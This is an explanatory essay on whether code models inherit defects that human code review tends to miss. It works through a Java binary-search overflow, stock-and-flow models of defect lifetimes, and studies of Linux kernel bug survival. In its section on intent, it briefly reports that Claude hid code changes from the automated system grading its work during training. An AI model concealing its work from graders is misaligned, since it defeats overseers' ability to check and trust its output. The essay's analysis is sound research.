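# Do code models trained on maintained repositories learn to write defects that reviewers miss?

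## The question and what it assumes

Code models are language models that write or complete computer programs. They learn by predicting large amounts of existing code, which contains defects. A defect, or bug, is a flaw in code that can make a program behave wrongly, and a vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit. Programmers remove defects mainly in code review, when someone other than the author reads a change before it joins the project, and in later repair, when somebody runs into a problem and fixes it. Both require someone to notice the defect. The selection hypothesis is the claim that review and repair therefore leave training code with a surplus of defects that people overlook, and that code models learn to write similar defects.

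### One change, two defects

Suppose a programmer adds a binary search function to a Java project. The function returns the position of a given number in a sorted list of whole numbers. It checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats with what is left.

```java
int find(int[] a, int key) {
    int lo = 0;
    int hi = a.length;             // defect: one place too far
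    while (lo <= hi) {
        int mid = (lo + hi) / 2;   // defect: the sum can overflow
        if (a[mid] == key) return mid;
        if (a[mid] < key) lo = mid + 1;
        else hi = mid - 1;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The comments are there to help the reader of this page; the programmer believes the function is right.

Java positions start at zero, so a list of ten numbers ends at position nine, and `hi` should start at `a.length - 1`. As written, the function crashes whenever somebody searches for a number larger than everything in the list. Most Java programmers who check the ends of the loop would catch this, and so would a test that searches for such a number.

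The midpoint line is harder because it computes an average, as the algorithm requires, and works on almost any list a programmer is likely to try. But a Java `int` cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, a little over 2.1 billion. When `lo` and `hi` add up to more than that, the sum wraps round to a negative number, so the midpoint is negative too, and the program tries to read a position that does not exist. The sum can only get that large in a list of roughly a billion elements or more.

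Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described finding the midpoint defect in the binary search he had written for Java's standard library, where it had been for about nine years when it broke someone's program. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* had contained the same error for two decades, in a program that Bentley had proved correct and tested. In Java the two defects produce the same error message, but they differ in how easily a reader sees them and how often an ordinary user triggers them.

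To submit the function, the programmer first saves it as a commit, a recorded change to the project's files. Git, a widely used program for keeping these records, stores a snapshot of what every file looks like at each commit. The sequence of commits is the project's version history, and the repository contains the files and that history.

The programmer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the main body of code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual process, in which collaborators comment on the change line by line, automated checks such as tests run against it, the author revises it, and somebody merges it once it has passed the required reviews and checks. The amount of reading involved varies widely. At Google, where engineers review nearly every change, one colleague's "looks good to me" is enough by default to vouch for correctness, but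 the owner of that part of the code and someone trained in the language's style must also approve. Often one person gives all three approvals. Google's engineers treat review as one safeguard among several, and they value it more for keeping code understandable than for catching bugs.

In this case the reviewer comments on `a.length`, the author corrects it, and that defect never reaches the main branch. But the reviewer reads the midpoint line as "the average of `lo` and `hi`" and moves on. The tests, which use lists of ten or a thousand numbers, pass.

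A tired reviewer might have approved both. The crash at the end of the list would then probably have turned up within days, because searching for a missing number is common, and the line number would have been in the error report. Somebody would have committed a fix, so the defect lifetime (the time between the commit that introduces a defect and the commit that fixes it) would have been short. The overflow happens only with a list of a billion elements, which this project may never have.

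The faulty version stays in the version history after a fix, however, because nearly everything a programmer does in Git adds data. The overflow is the only defect in a copy of the newest snapshot, but a copy of the full history also includes the defect the tired reviewer missed and its correction.

Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, a public collection of source code from 224 million GitHub repositories, contains one snapshot of each, taken at the newest commit on its default branch when the corpus was collected. Other corpora also include history. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a code model of the same name whose training data included 74 million commits. The model was trained to predict each change from the commit message and the surrounding files.

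Training on such a corpus begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and code piece by piece. Later training adjusts the model using examples, human ratings or test results. Anthropic (2026) describes its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model as pretrained on large and diverse datasets, then given substantial further training to make it a useful assistant. The surviving overflow would be in the pretraining data, along with every other copy of binary search in the corpus.

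### The selection hypothesis as a chain

The idea that finding bugs leaves subtler ones behind is much older than code models. In *Software Testing Techniques*, Beizer (1990) called it the pesticide paradox, writing that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method doesn't work against. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) come close to applying this idea to training data when they describe the bugs in training code as slips that got past unit tests (small automated tests of single functions) and perhaps past code review. Getting from that description to a prediction about AI-written software takes six claims.

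1. Noticeable defects disappear sooner. Reviewers stop more of them before merging, and users and maintainers find the rest faster. This can only happen in a maintained repository, meaning a project whose contributors review changes and fix reported defects. Much public code consists of exercises and personal pages that never had a second reader, and no filter of this kind has touched it.

2. The surviving defects are hard for reviewers to notice. Survival alone does not establish this. A glaring mistake can last ten years in a file that nobody opens, and maintainers sometimes know about a defect and leave it alone because it bothers no one. The binary search is a useful case because neither excuse applies: programs called the library function constantly, and Bentley's version sat in a well-known textbook. It also shows that "hard to notice" depends on the reader. Since Bloch publicised the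 overflow, a reviewer who knows the story can spot it at a glance.

3. Training corpora preserve the skew. A snapshot of a well-kept project would do so. A corpus that mixes in abandoned projects, old copies of files or whole version histories brings back defects that somebody has already found and fixed, and these are presumably the more noticeable ones.

4. Models reproduce it. Prediction favours whatever is common in the training data, so a defect that sits in most published versions of an algorithm is a likely thing for a model to write. Bloch thought that very few correct binary searches had ever appeared in print, at least for mainstream programming languages. But models can also make errors that they did not copy. Many correct binary searches do start `hi` at `a.length`; they loop only while `lo` is less than `hi`, and they update `hi` differently. A model that blended the two conventions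 could produce the crash at the end of the list even if no file in its corpus contained it.

5. Later training does not erase the skew. One common method rewards a model when its code passes unit tests, as *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes, and other training aims directly at safer code. Either could remove inherited defects. Tests on short lists, though, would penalise the crash and give full marks to the overflow, so this stage might leave the skew in place or even add to it.

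6. Reviewers therefore catch a smaller share of the defects in AI-written code than of those in human-written code. For this the skew has to be large enough to matter in practice. It also has to concern the same reviewers: a defect that slipped past a volunteer maintainer in 2009 may not slip past a security engineer today.

The chain can break at any of these points. If each claim had, purely for illustration, an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 percent. The final prediction could still be true if the chain broke, because reviewers might miss more AI-written defects for other reasons, such as the fluency of the code or too much trust in the tool that wrote it. A low catch rate is therefore weak evidence for the selection hypothesis unless someone has also checked the steps in between.

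None of the six claims involves intent on the model's part. A student who learned binary search from *Programming Pearls* would have written the overflow bug too, without meaning to hide it from anyone. Similarly, Spinellis (2026) writes in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that code from language models tends to look right even when it is wrong, because the models produce the next most probable pieces of text. Concealment that looks deliberate is a separate subject. For example, Anthropic reports that during some training exercises, Claude hid code changes from the automated system grading its work. The selection hypothesis would apply just as well to a model that never did this.

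### Number, kind and catch rate

People arguing about AI-written code often conflate the number of defects a model writes, the kinds of defects it writes, and the review catch rate, which is the share of defects in a proposed change that reviewers notice before merging it. Each of these can change without the others changing.

In an invented example, human programmers write a batch of changes with 100 defects, 60 noticeable and 40 subtle. Reviewers catch 70 percent of the noticeable defects and 10 percent of the subtle ones. The table compares this batch with three others of the same size that a model might write.

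| Who wrote the batch | Noticeable | Subtle | Caught | Catch rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 60 | 40 | 46 | 46% | 54 |
| A model with fewer defects, mostly subtle | 10 | 40 | 11 | 22% | 39 |
| A model with twice the defects, in the usual mix | 120 | 80 | 92 | 46% | 108 |
| A model with the human number and mix, but hurried reviewers | 60 | 40 | 32 | 32% | 68 |

(The hurried reviewers catch 50 percent of the noticeable defects and 5 percent of the subtle ones.)

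The selection hypothesis predicts a shift towards subtle defects. In the table, that shift halves the catch rate, even though reviewers catch the same share of each kind of defect as before. The project still ends up with fewer defects than when people wrote the code, because the model in the table makes half as many mistakes. AI-written code could therefore be an improvement even if the hypothesis is entirely right.

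Doubling the number of defects in the code sends twice as many into the project without changing the share that reviewers catch. A study that finds more bugs in AI-written code therefore does not show whether those bugs are harder to see. Hurried reviewers also catch a smaller share, even when the code is the same. A fair test would give the same reviewers human-written and AI-written changes, with the same time for each, and would record the kinds of defects as well as the totals.

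The catch rate is also the hardest of the three to measure. Its denominator includes the defects that reviewers missed, and nobody can count those until they surface. The binary search defect took nine years to surface in one place and twenty in another. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting known defects, but they must then decide in advance what a realistic defect looks like. Google's engineers call code review's benefit in catching bugs well established but "imprecisely measured".

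## How review and repair change the mix of defects in a snapshot

The comparison of batches above covered defects only up to the merge. People who build training corpora copy the repository later, after maintainers have fixed some of the merged defects and programmers have added new ones. The defects in the copy therefore depend on how many enter the code each year and how long they stay there.

In another invented project, developers write 200 noticeable and 20 subtle defects a year. Reviewers catch 60 percent of the noticeable ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones, so 80 and 18 a year reach the main branch. A noticeable defect then lasts three months on average before somebody finds and fixes it, and a subtle one lasts four years. Once the project has run like this for long enough, a snapshot from any day contains about 20 noticeable and 72 subtle defects.

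| | Noticeable | Subtle | Subtle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written per year | 200 | 20 | 9% |
| Merged per year | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| Present in a snapshot | 20 | 72 | 78% |

The last row comes from a formula that applies to each kind of defect separately:

*number in the snapshot = number written per year × (1 − review catch rate) × mean lifetime in years*

This is 200 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 20 for the noticeable defects and 20 × 0.9 × 4 = 72 for the subtle ones.

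### Where the formula comes from

The number of defects written per year depends on how much code the authors produce and how error-prone they are. One minus the catch rate is the fraction that reviewers miss, so multiplying it by the number written gives the yearly inflow of defects into the main branch. The mean lifetime covers only merged defects and depends on how many people run or read the code, how visibly it fails, and whether maintainers fix what users report.

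To see why inflow is multiplied by lifetime, suppose every subtle defect lasts exactly four years. The snapshot then contains only the subtle defects introduced in the past four years, which at 18 a year is 4 × 18 = 72. Real lifetimes vary, but the result is the same if they average four years. Kaplan (2003) makes this argument for a human population in *Systems of Flow, with Application to the Stable Population Model*, a set of lecture notes on infectious disease, and it applies directly to defects.

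The defects in the snapshot that are *a* years old are the ones that entered the code *a* years ago and that nobody has fixed since. Their number is the inflow multiplied by S(*a*), the fraction of defects that survive to age *a*. Adding up all the ages gives the inflow multiplied by the area under the curve S. Whatever the curve's shape, that area is the mean lifetime, because a defect that lasts three years counts as a survivor at every age up to three and so adds three years to the total. In queueing theory, this result is known as Little's theorem, which relates the average number of customers in a shop to how often they arrive and how long they stay.

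Epidemiologists use a version of this rule in which prevalence (the number of people who have a disease now) equals incidence (the number who develop it per year) times mean duration. Addona, Asgharian and Wolfson (2008), in *On the incidence-prevalence relation and length-biased sampling*, used it to estimate the incidence of dementia among elderly Canadians. They took prevalence from a 1991 screening that had found 821 people with dementia among 10,263, and divided it by mean survival. This requires a constant incidence, which they considered reasonable for dementia and doubtful for infections.

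### Length-biased sampling

This kind of screening misses everyone who developed dementia and died before it took place. The people it finds have lived with the disease longer, on average, than patients in general. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling, and a snapshot of code has the same bias. A defect that lasts four years is in the code on sixteen times as many days as one that lasts three months, so a snapshot from a randomly chosen day is sixteen times as likely to include it.

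If the lifetimes *x* of all merged defects have the distribution f(*x*), the lifetimes of the defects in a snapshot have the distribution *x* f(*x*) divided by the mean lifetime of all merged defects. *Estimating duration in sex work from cross-sectional studies*, which deals with the same bias in surveys of people, also gives the mean of this new distribution, which is the mean for all merged defects multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of their lifetimes divided by their mean. In the worked example, the average merged defect lasts a little over eleven months. The average defect in the snapshot will have lasted more than six years by the time somebody fixes it, if each kind of defect has its own constant discovery rate (the chance per unit of time that somebody finds and fixes a defect that is still there).

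The bias can be just as large in real hospital data. Doerken, Zingg and colleagues (2019), in *Abstracts from the 5th International Conference on Prevention & Infection Control*, reanalysed a survey of the patients present in Geneva hospitals at one time. The average stay fell from 47 days to 12 when the researchers gave long-staying patients proportionally less weight. The share of patients with an infection caught in hospital fell from 17 percent to 6.1 percent, because infected patients were over-represented among the long stays. An estimate of infection risk based on the uncorrected survey would have been almost three times too high.

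The same correction would turn the 78 percent in the snapshot back into the 18 percent at the merge. Authors write one subtle defect for every ten noticeable ones. Review multiplies this ratio of subtle to noticeable defects by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and repair multiplies it by 4/0.25, or 16. With these invented numbers, most of the skew arises after the merge, so a study that measured only what reviewers catch would miss most of it.

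### Fewer defects of both kinds

Review and repair do not create subtle defects. The snapshot contains 72 of them, although developers write only 20 a year, because it holds several years' worth. A fairer comparison is with the same project after ten years without any review or repair, when it would contain 2,000 noticeable and 200 subtle defects. With review and repair, it would contain about 20 noticeable and 66 subtle defects after the same period. The subtle share rises only because review and repair reduce noticeable defects by 99 percent and subtle ones by two thirds.

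Nearly all of the code is also correct. If the project has 100,000 lines and each defect occupies one line, the 92 defects affect fewer than one line in a thousand. A model that imitated this snapshot perfectly would make few mistakes, most of them subtle, much like the model with fewer defects in the earlier comparison of batches.

### Why discovery rates or catch rates have to differ

Chance alone can keep a defect in the code for a long time. Suppose that reviewers caught every kind of defect equally often, and that every merged defect had the same constant discovery rate *r*. The fraction surviving to age *t* would then be e^(−*rt*), and the mean lifetime would be 1/*r*. Kaplan points out that when lifetimes are exponential like this, the time an individual has left does not depend on its age. A ten-year-old defect would be as easy to find as one merged this morning, and would have survived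 only by luck. A model trained on a snapshot full of old defects would therefore learn nothing from them about what people overlook.

The selection hypothesis therefore needs defects to differ from one another, either in how often reviewers catch them or in how quickly people discover them later. In the worked example they differ in both. Suppose each kind has a constant discovery rate of its own, equal to one divided by its mean lifetime: 4 per year for noticeable defects and 0.25 per year for subtle ones. Fenner, Levene and Loizou (2015), in *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions*, give the general formula for such a mixture. With 82 percent of merged defects noticeable and 18 percent subtle, the surviving fraction is

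*S(t) = 0.82 e^(−4t) + 0.18 e^(−0.25t)*

The next table follows one year's merged defects as they age.

| Time since merge | Still in the code | Subtle share of survivors | Average discovery rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18% | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 27% | 59% | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 16% | 91% | 0.6 |
| 2 years | 11% | over 99% | 0.26 |

The average discovery rate of the remaining defects falls by more than 90 percent in two years because the easy ones have been removed, although no single defect has become harder to find. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) compares debugging to a fox that catches the slowest rabbits first, which raises the average speed of the rest.

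Engineers have seen this effect in machines. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes how the statistician Frank Proschan studied equipment failures in a fleet of aircraft. In the pooled records, the failure rate appeared to fall over time, which is strange for equipment that wears out. But each plane's failures, taken separately, fitted a constant rate. The apparent decline came from pooling planes with different rates.

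A mixture of rates also puts the median lifetime further below the mean than a single rate would. With a single constant rate, half of the defects are gone when e^(−*rt*) reaches one half, at ln 2 (about 0.69) times the mean. The mean in the example is 343 days, so a single rate would give a median of 238 days, but the mixture's median is 84 days. Most merged defects are noticeable and disappear quickly, which lowers the median, while a long tail of defects that last for years keeps the mean high. After five years, about 5 percent of the merged defects are still in the code, ten times as many as a single rate with the same mean would leave.

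Measured bug lifetimes tend to include more long-lived bugs than the best-fitting exponential curve predicts. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025), for instance, found this pattern in two collections of real bugs.

Real projects presumably have a range of discovery rates rather than two. Brady and colleagues calculated that if each bug's chance of remaining falls exponentially with testing, at rates that vary widely between bugs, then over a broad range the chance that the next test fails is roughly *k*/*t*, where *t* is the number of tests so far and *k* is a constant. This agrees with an earlier study of bugs in IBM's mainframe operating systems. Under this formula, ten times as much testing makes failures ten times rarer but removes only about 2.3*k* bugs, however much testing came before. A heavily tested program can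 therefore fail very rarely while still containing many defects, nearly all of them hard to trigger.

### What a long tail leaves open

A long tail can appear even if defects don't differ. The discovery rate of every defect might fall as the code ages, because users try a new feature heavily for a few months and programmers then stop reading the file. Medical statisticians face the same ambiguity. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* notes that an observed difference in risk between two groups of patients may shrink over time because the frailest patients die first, or because the underlying difference is shrinking. Lifetimes alone are often not enough to tell which explanation is right.

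Even if the rates do differ, the worked example uses "subtle" for two different properties, being hard for a reviewer to see and being slow to turn up afterwards. Measurements are needed to tell whether defects with one property tend to have the other. A memory leak that no reviewer would spot may crash a busy server in its first week, while an obvious mistake can last for years in a file that nobody opens.

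*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gives the conditions under which two checks reinforce each other. It assigns each possible fault a probability that a given check misses it. If two reviewers apply the same check independently, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is the average of the squared probabilities. This is at least as large as the square of the average probability, and the two are equal only if all faults are equally hard to find. So when one reviewer misses a fault, that is evidence that the next reviewer will find it hard to detect too.

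We can gauge the strength of this evidence from the example, in which the reviewers miss 98 of 220 defects, or 45 percent. A second team with the same abilities would miss 48 of those 98, or 49 percent, and one third of the 48 would be subtle.

Littlewood and colleagues show that when two checks differ, as review and later discovery by users do, a fault that slips past one can be either more or less likely to slip past the other. It is more likely to do so only if the faults that are hard for one check to find tend to be hard for the other too. If the opposite holds, the second check tends to catch what the first missed. Suppose the lifetimes in the worked example were reversed, so that the defects reviewers easily see last four years and the ones they overlook last three months. The snapshot would then contain 320 defects that are easy for a reviewer to see and about 4 that are hard. The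 hard ones would make up 1 percent of the defects in the snapshot, far below their 9 percent share of the defects originally written.

This seems a more serious threat to the selection hypothesis than any doubt about the formula, and only evidence about reviewers can settle it.

### Changing the other assumptions

The next table changes the worked example in one respect at a time.

| Change | Noticeable | Subtle | Subtle share |
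|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 72 | 78% |
| No review | 50 | 80 | 62% |
| Both kinds last one year on average | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| Inflow has doubled every year | 17 | 19 | 53% |
| Project is one year old | 20 | 16 | 45% |

Without review, 62 percent of the defects in the snapshot are still subtle. A single maintainer who merges everything unread but fixes what users report could therefore produce most of the skew. The 62 percent may be too low, because it is calculated as if the extra noticeable defects last three months like the rest, and many of them would probably be obvious enough to be fixed sooner.

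If both kinds of defect have the same mean lifetime, repair removes them in the same proportion, and the snapshot has the same mix of defects as the merged code. Epidemiologists also need this condition to infer new cases from a snapshot. *Reporting of structural population assumptions in prevalence-based studies of animal feeding operations* (2026) lists it, along with a steady state, among the assumptions that health researchers should report.

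A steady state is a lot to ask of a software project. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, tracked the number of known but unpatched vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects from 2016 to 2024. Discoveries came in bursts, with patches trailing behind, and the researchers had to cut the record into segments before their model would fit. (They counted from the discovery of a vulnerability, so their figures measure the speed of patching and leave out the time before anyone noticed.)

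When the inflow of defects varies, the stock is the sum of the inflow at each past date multiplied by the fraction surviving since then. *Nonparametric Incidence Estimation From Prevalent Cohort Survival Data* (Carone, Asgharian and Wang, 2009) gives the general equation. If the inflow grows at a steady rate *g* and each kind of defect has a constant discovery rate, the sum is today's inflow × L/(1 + *g*L), where L is the mean lifetime. Growth reduces the stock of long-lived defects most, because they come from earlier years, when the project was producing less code. If the inflow doubles every year and has now reached 18 subtle defects and 80 others, the subtle share of the stock is 53 percent. Faster growth would bring it down towards the 18 percent at the merge.

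A young project is in a similar position, since its subtle defects have had no time to accumulate. A feature freeze has the opposite effect. If the steady-state project added no new code for a year while maintainers kept fixing bugs, about 56 subtle defects would remain and almost no noticeable ones.

If a corpus contains version histories, the subtle share also depends on what its builders take from them. If they include each merged change once, every defect counts once however long it lasted, and the subtle share is 18 percent. If they also include the drafts that developers submitted before review, the share falls towards 9 percent. If they instead store a full copy of the project at every commit and remove no duplicates, a defect appears once for each commit made during its lifetime. The four-year defects then appear sixteen times as often as the three-month ones, and the share returns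 to 78 percent. Seed-Coder's training on commits partly resembles both including changes once and storing full copies, because each change comes with surrounding files that contain whatever defects were there at the time.

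## How long defects survive, and which kinds last

The worked example used invented mean lifetimes of three months for noticeable defects and four years for subtle ones, and this difference caused most of the skew in its snapshot. Measuring a real lifetime requires the dates when the defect was introduced and fixed. The fix date is usually easy to find, but the commit that introduced the defect is harder to identify because nobody knew at the time that anything had gone wrong.

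### Dating a defect

Linux kernel developers often trace bugs to the commits that introduced them themselves. By convention, a developer who fixes a bug adds a line to the commit message beginning "Fixes:", followed by the identifier of the commit that caused it. A script can collect these pairs of commits and subtract their dates to calculate how long each bug lasted.

Most projects have no such habit, so researchers work backwards from the lines that a fix changed. Git can show which commit last touched each of those lines, and any of these commits may have introduced the defect. The simplest method picks the most recent one, which gives a minimum lifetime. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, tested this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had traced by hand, and its estimates were almost a year too short on average.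 Their own method averages the dates of all the candidate commits, with more weight on commits that account for more of the lines. Its estimates were 117 days too long on average, but the individual errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days. Tracing of this kind is therefore useful for estimating the average lifetime of many defects, but close to useless for a single defect.

Tracing bugs to their origin also loses many cases. In *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) began with 44,102 problems reported by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them generated inputs (fuzzing), and could trace 8,827 to a likely origin. The median lifespan was 324 days, but the median time from report to fix was two days. These bugs, at least, lasted because nobody had noticed them, not because maintainers left known bugs unfixed.

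In all of these methods, a defect enters the data only after somebody has found it, which distorts the figures for recent code most. Suppose that bugs of some kind last four years on average, with a constant discovery rate, and take the ones that developers introduced exactly four years ago. About 37 percent are still in the code. The others lasted only 1.7 years on average, which is the figure a study of fixed bugs would report.

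When a medical study ends, researchers typically count patients who are still alive as survivors up to that date. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) did the same for known vulnerabilities that some older version of the kernel had not yet fixed. This method can't account for defects that nobody has found, because they aren't in the data.

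### 125,183 kernel bugs

The largest collection of bug lifetimes comes from Qu (2026), *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, which covers every tagged fix in the Linux kernel's Git history from 2005 to the first days of 2026. The 125,183 bugs in it had a mean lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7. The collection leaves out most of the kernel's fixes, because only 28 percent of the about 448,000 commits that mention a fix have a usable tag.

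If every bug had the same constant discovery rate, the median time to discovery would be 1.46 years, or 0.69 times the mean.

| | Qu's bugs | One constant rate, same mean |
|---|---|---|
| Median lifetime | 0.7 years | 1.46 years |
| Fixed within a year | 57% | 38% |
| Lasted five years or more | 13.5% | 9% |
| Lasted ten years or more | 4.2% | 0.9% |

More bugs disappear quickly than would be expected if all bugs disappeared at a single rate, and more than four times as many as expected last a decade. A mix of easy-to-find and hard-to-find bugs would produce this pattern, but so would some other causes.

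Better tools are one of them. Kernel developers have had syzkaller, a powerful fuzzer, since 2015, along with several other automatic checkers. If bugs from 2008 were found only once such tools existed, and the same tools caught bugs from 2020 within weeks, then combining the two groups would produce a long tail of survival times even if all the bugs present in any one year were equally easy to find.

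Cut-offs in the data can have the same effect when the supply of code is uneven. Linux moved to Git in 2005, so a bug in older code may be recorded as introduced in 2005. Alexopoulos and colleagues removed such cases from their reference set. Developers were also slow to adopt the tag. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, found it on 4 percent of kernel commits in 2015 and on 15 to 18 percent from 2019 onwards. An old bug therefore tends to appear in the record only if it survived until developers were using the tag, while a recent one appears only if somebody has already fixed it. Qu found that none of the bugs from 2010 had been fixed within a year, against 69 percent of those from 2022, and she took this as real progress. The zero more likely means that people fixed bugs quickly in 2010 but didn't tag the fixes.

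Beale's own approach avoids most of these problems. (AI models did the analysis and wrote nearly all of the text, under Beale's direction.) It counts how many fixes per year all commits of a given age attract, rather than collecting lifetimes, so it includes commits with no known faults. One of the populations consists of commits that were themselves fixes. In 2025, these attracted further fixes at a yearly rate per thousand commits of 275 during their first month, 23 in the second half of their first year, 9.7 between the ages of one and three, and 2.0 after the age of five.

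These numbers fall by more than 90 percent within the first year and then take about two years to halve. If all defects had the same constant discovery rate, the numbers would shrink by the same proportion every year. The rate at each age barely changed between 2019 and 2025, so improving tools cannot explain the decline over that period. Beale points out that discovery rates spread over several orders of magnitude would produce a decline of roughly this shape. Developers also rewrite old lines and may look at old code less, which could contribute to the decline. Still, the decline is better evidence than any list of lifetimes that some kernel bugs are much harder to find than others.

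The consequences for a snapshot are large. Bugs that lasted at least five years were 13.5 percent of the bugs in Qu's record, but on an average day they would have made up at least 42 percent of the recorded bugs in the code. (Counting 9.3 percent of the bugs as lasting five years and 4.2 percent as lasting ten, which is the least they can have lasted, already accounts for 0.89 of the 2.1 years in the mean.)

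### The kinds of bug that last

Qu also sorted bugs by type, using keywords in the commit messages. Race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of two parts of a program running at the same time, lasted longest, at 5.1 years on average. Null dereferences, in which the program tries to use a pointer that doesn't point to anything, usually cause an immediate crash, and they lasted 2.2 years. The table's last column multiplies each type's count by its mean lifetime, following the rule that stock is inflow times lifetime.

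| Type | Bugs | Mean (years) | Median (years) | Share of fixed bugs | Estimated share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race condition | 1,188 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 7% | 13% |
| Integer overflow | 298 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2% | 2% |
| Use of memory already freed | 2,963 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 18% | 20% |
| Memory leak | 2,846 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 17% | 19% |
| Buffer overflow | 399 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 2% | 3% |
| Reference-count error | 2,209 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 13% | 13% |
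| Null dereference | 4,931 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 30% | 23% |
| Deadlock | 1,683 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 10% | 8% |

Repair skews the mix of defects modestly. It raises the ratio of race conditions to null dereferences by a factor of 2.3, compared with a factor of 16 between subtle and noticeable defects in the invented example. Training a model on the bugs still in the kernel would expose it to nearly the same mix of types as training it on all the bugs that developers merged.

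The estimate is rough, since these eight types cover only 13 percent of Qu's bugs. It probably understates the share of race conditions, because bugs that take longer to find are more likely to be still undiscovered. But some of the recorded races may be theoretical. Qu notes that commit messages sometimes describe a "possible race" that nobody has ever triggered, and a bug that affects nobody can easily last for years.

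In each of the eight types, the median lifetime is well below 0.69 times the mean, the ratio expected if defects were fixed at a constant rate. Null dereferences have a median of 0.7 years, where a constant rate would give 1.5. So most of the variation in lifetime is within types. A null dereference in code that every machine runs at startup should be gone within days, while one in code that the kernel runs only when memory runs out could last a decade.

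A bug's location seems to matter more than its type. Bugs in the kernel's drivers for CAN bus, a network used in cars, lasted 4.2 years on average, compared with 1.1 years for bugs in BPF, which runs small user-supplied programs inside the kernel. Qu suggests that CAN bus is a niche with little testing, while BPF has fuzzers devoted to it. If old bugs are mostly ordinary mistakes in rarely exercised code, a model that learned from them would learn ordinary mistakes, which would weaken the selection hypothesis.

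### A leak that lasted nineteen years

One of the oldest bugs in Qu's collection was introduced in August 2006, when Patrick McHardy fixed a deadlock in netfilter, the part of the kernel that filters network traffic and keeps a list of open connections. When a program requests that list, the kernel sends it in portions and records which connection to resume from. The kernel also keeps a reference count for each connection, which is the number of parts of the kernel still using it, and frees the connection's memory when the count reaches zero.

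After McHardy's change, the kernel could stop twice in a row at the same connection. When it did, it added two to the tally but later subtracted only one, so the tally never reached zero and the kernel never freed the memory. On a machine running containers (isolated environments that share one kernel), shutting down a container could hang forever.

Florian Westphal fixed the leak in August 2025. To reproduce it, he had to run a particular test script repeatedly for about twenty minutes. Apparently nobody had done that in nineteen years, or at least nobody had tracked down the resulting leak.

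Qu has built a classifier that estimates the risk that a commit introduces a vulnerability. It rated the 2006 commit as high risk, at 72 percent. One signal was that the patch removed a call that lowers the reference count but kept a call that raises it. A reviewer in 2006 could have seen the same signal, so the leak may have lasted because it almost never caused trouble rather than because it was impossible to see in the patch.

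This is one case, picked with hindsight, and the classifier may have had an advantage because Qu trained it for her test on commits up to 2023, a period that includes this case. On commits from 2024, it caught 92 percent of those that introduced bugs and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of the safe ones. Those results cover only bugs found by January 2026. Determining whether long-lived defects are hard to see in review requires evidence about reviewers.

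### A study that found no difference between types

Alexopoulos and colleagues studied only vulnerabilities, and their results look quite different from Qu's. They used 5,914 entries from the CVE list, a public register of known vulnerabilities, covering 11 projects written mainly in C or C++, including Linux, Firefox and the browser Chromium. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, a little over four years. The median was 1,078 days, compared with the 1,041 expected from that mean if every vulnerability had the same constant chance of being discovered each day. An exponential curve fitted the data significantly better than the long-tailed alternatives they tried.

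Alexopoulos and colleagues then sorted the vulnerabilities into six types. In the pooled data, some types lasted longer than others, as earlier researchers had found, but the differences were not statistically significant within Linux, Firefox or Chromium alone. The pooled differences arose because vulnerabilities of all types are found more slowly in some projects than in others, and the projects have different proportions of each type. Violations of standard coding practice, such as infinite loops, were the longest-lived type in the pooled data, at 1,761 days, but the shortest-lived type in Firefox, at 715. The team concluded that their evidence is consistent with people discovering a project's vulnerabilities in random order.

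If that held for defects in general, repair would not add to the skew, and only review could have changed the mix of defects. This matches the version of the worked example where both kinds of defect last equally long.

The two studies disagree about the shape of the distribution and about the effect of type. The first disagreement is easier to resolve. Developers often fix a bug before the next release without ever requesting a CVE number, which Alexopoulos and colleagues say happens with many bugs that fuzzers find. The CVE list would then lack a large share of the quick fixes on the left side of Qu's distribution. In the two-rate example, hard-to-find defects made up 91 percent of the survivors after one year, and a group made up almost entirely of one kind has an almost constant discovery rate. An exponential curve with a mean of four years could therefore be the slowly discovered part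 of a mixture.

Studies of ordinary bugs support this reading. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* found too many long-lived bugs for an exponential curve, although its method of dating bugs makes lifetimes look shorter than they are. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories at the start of 2025 and collected the 2,457 bugs in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. A heavy-tailed curve fitted the timing of the fixes better than an exponential one. By extrapolation, maintainers would fix 7,200 to 9,400 of the snapshots' bugs within ten years, so roughly 70 percent of those were still in the code when the 18 months ended.

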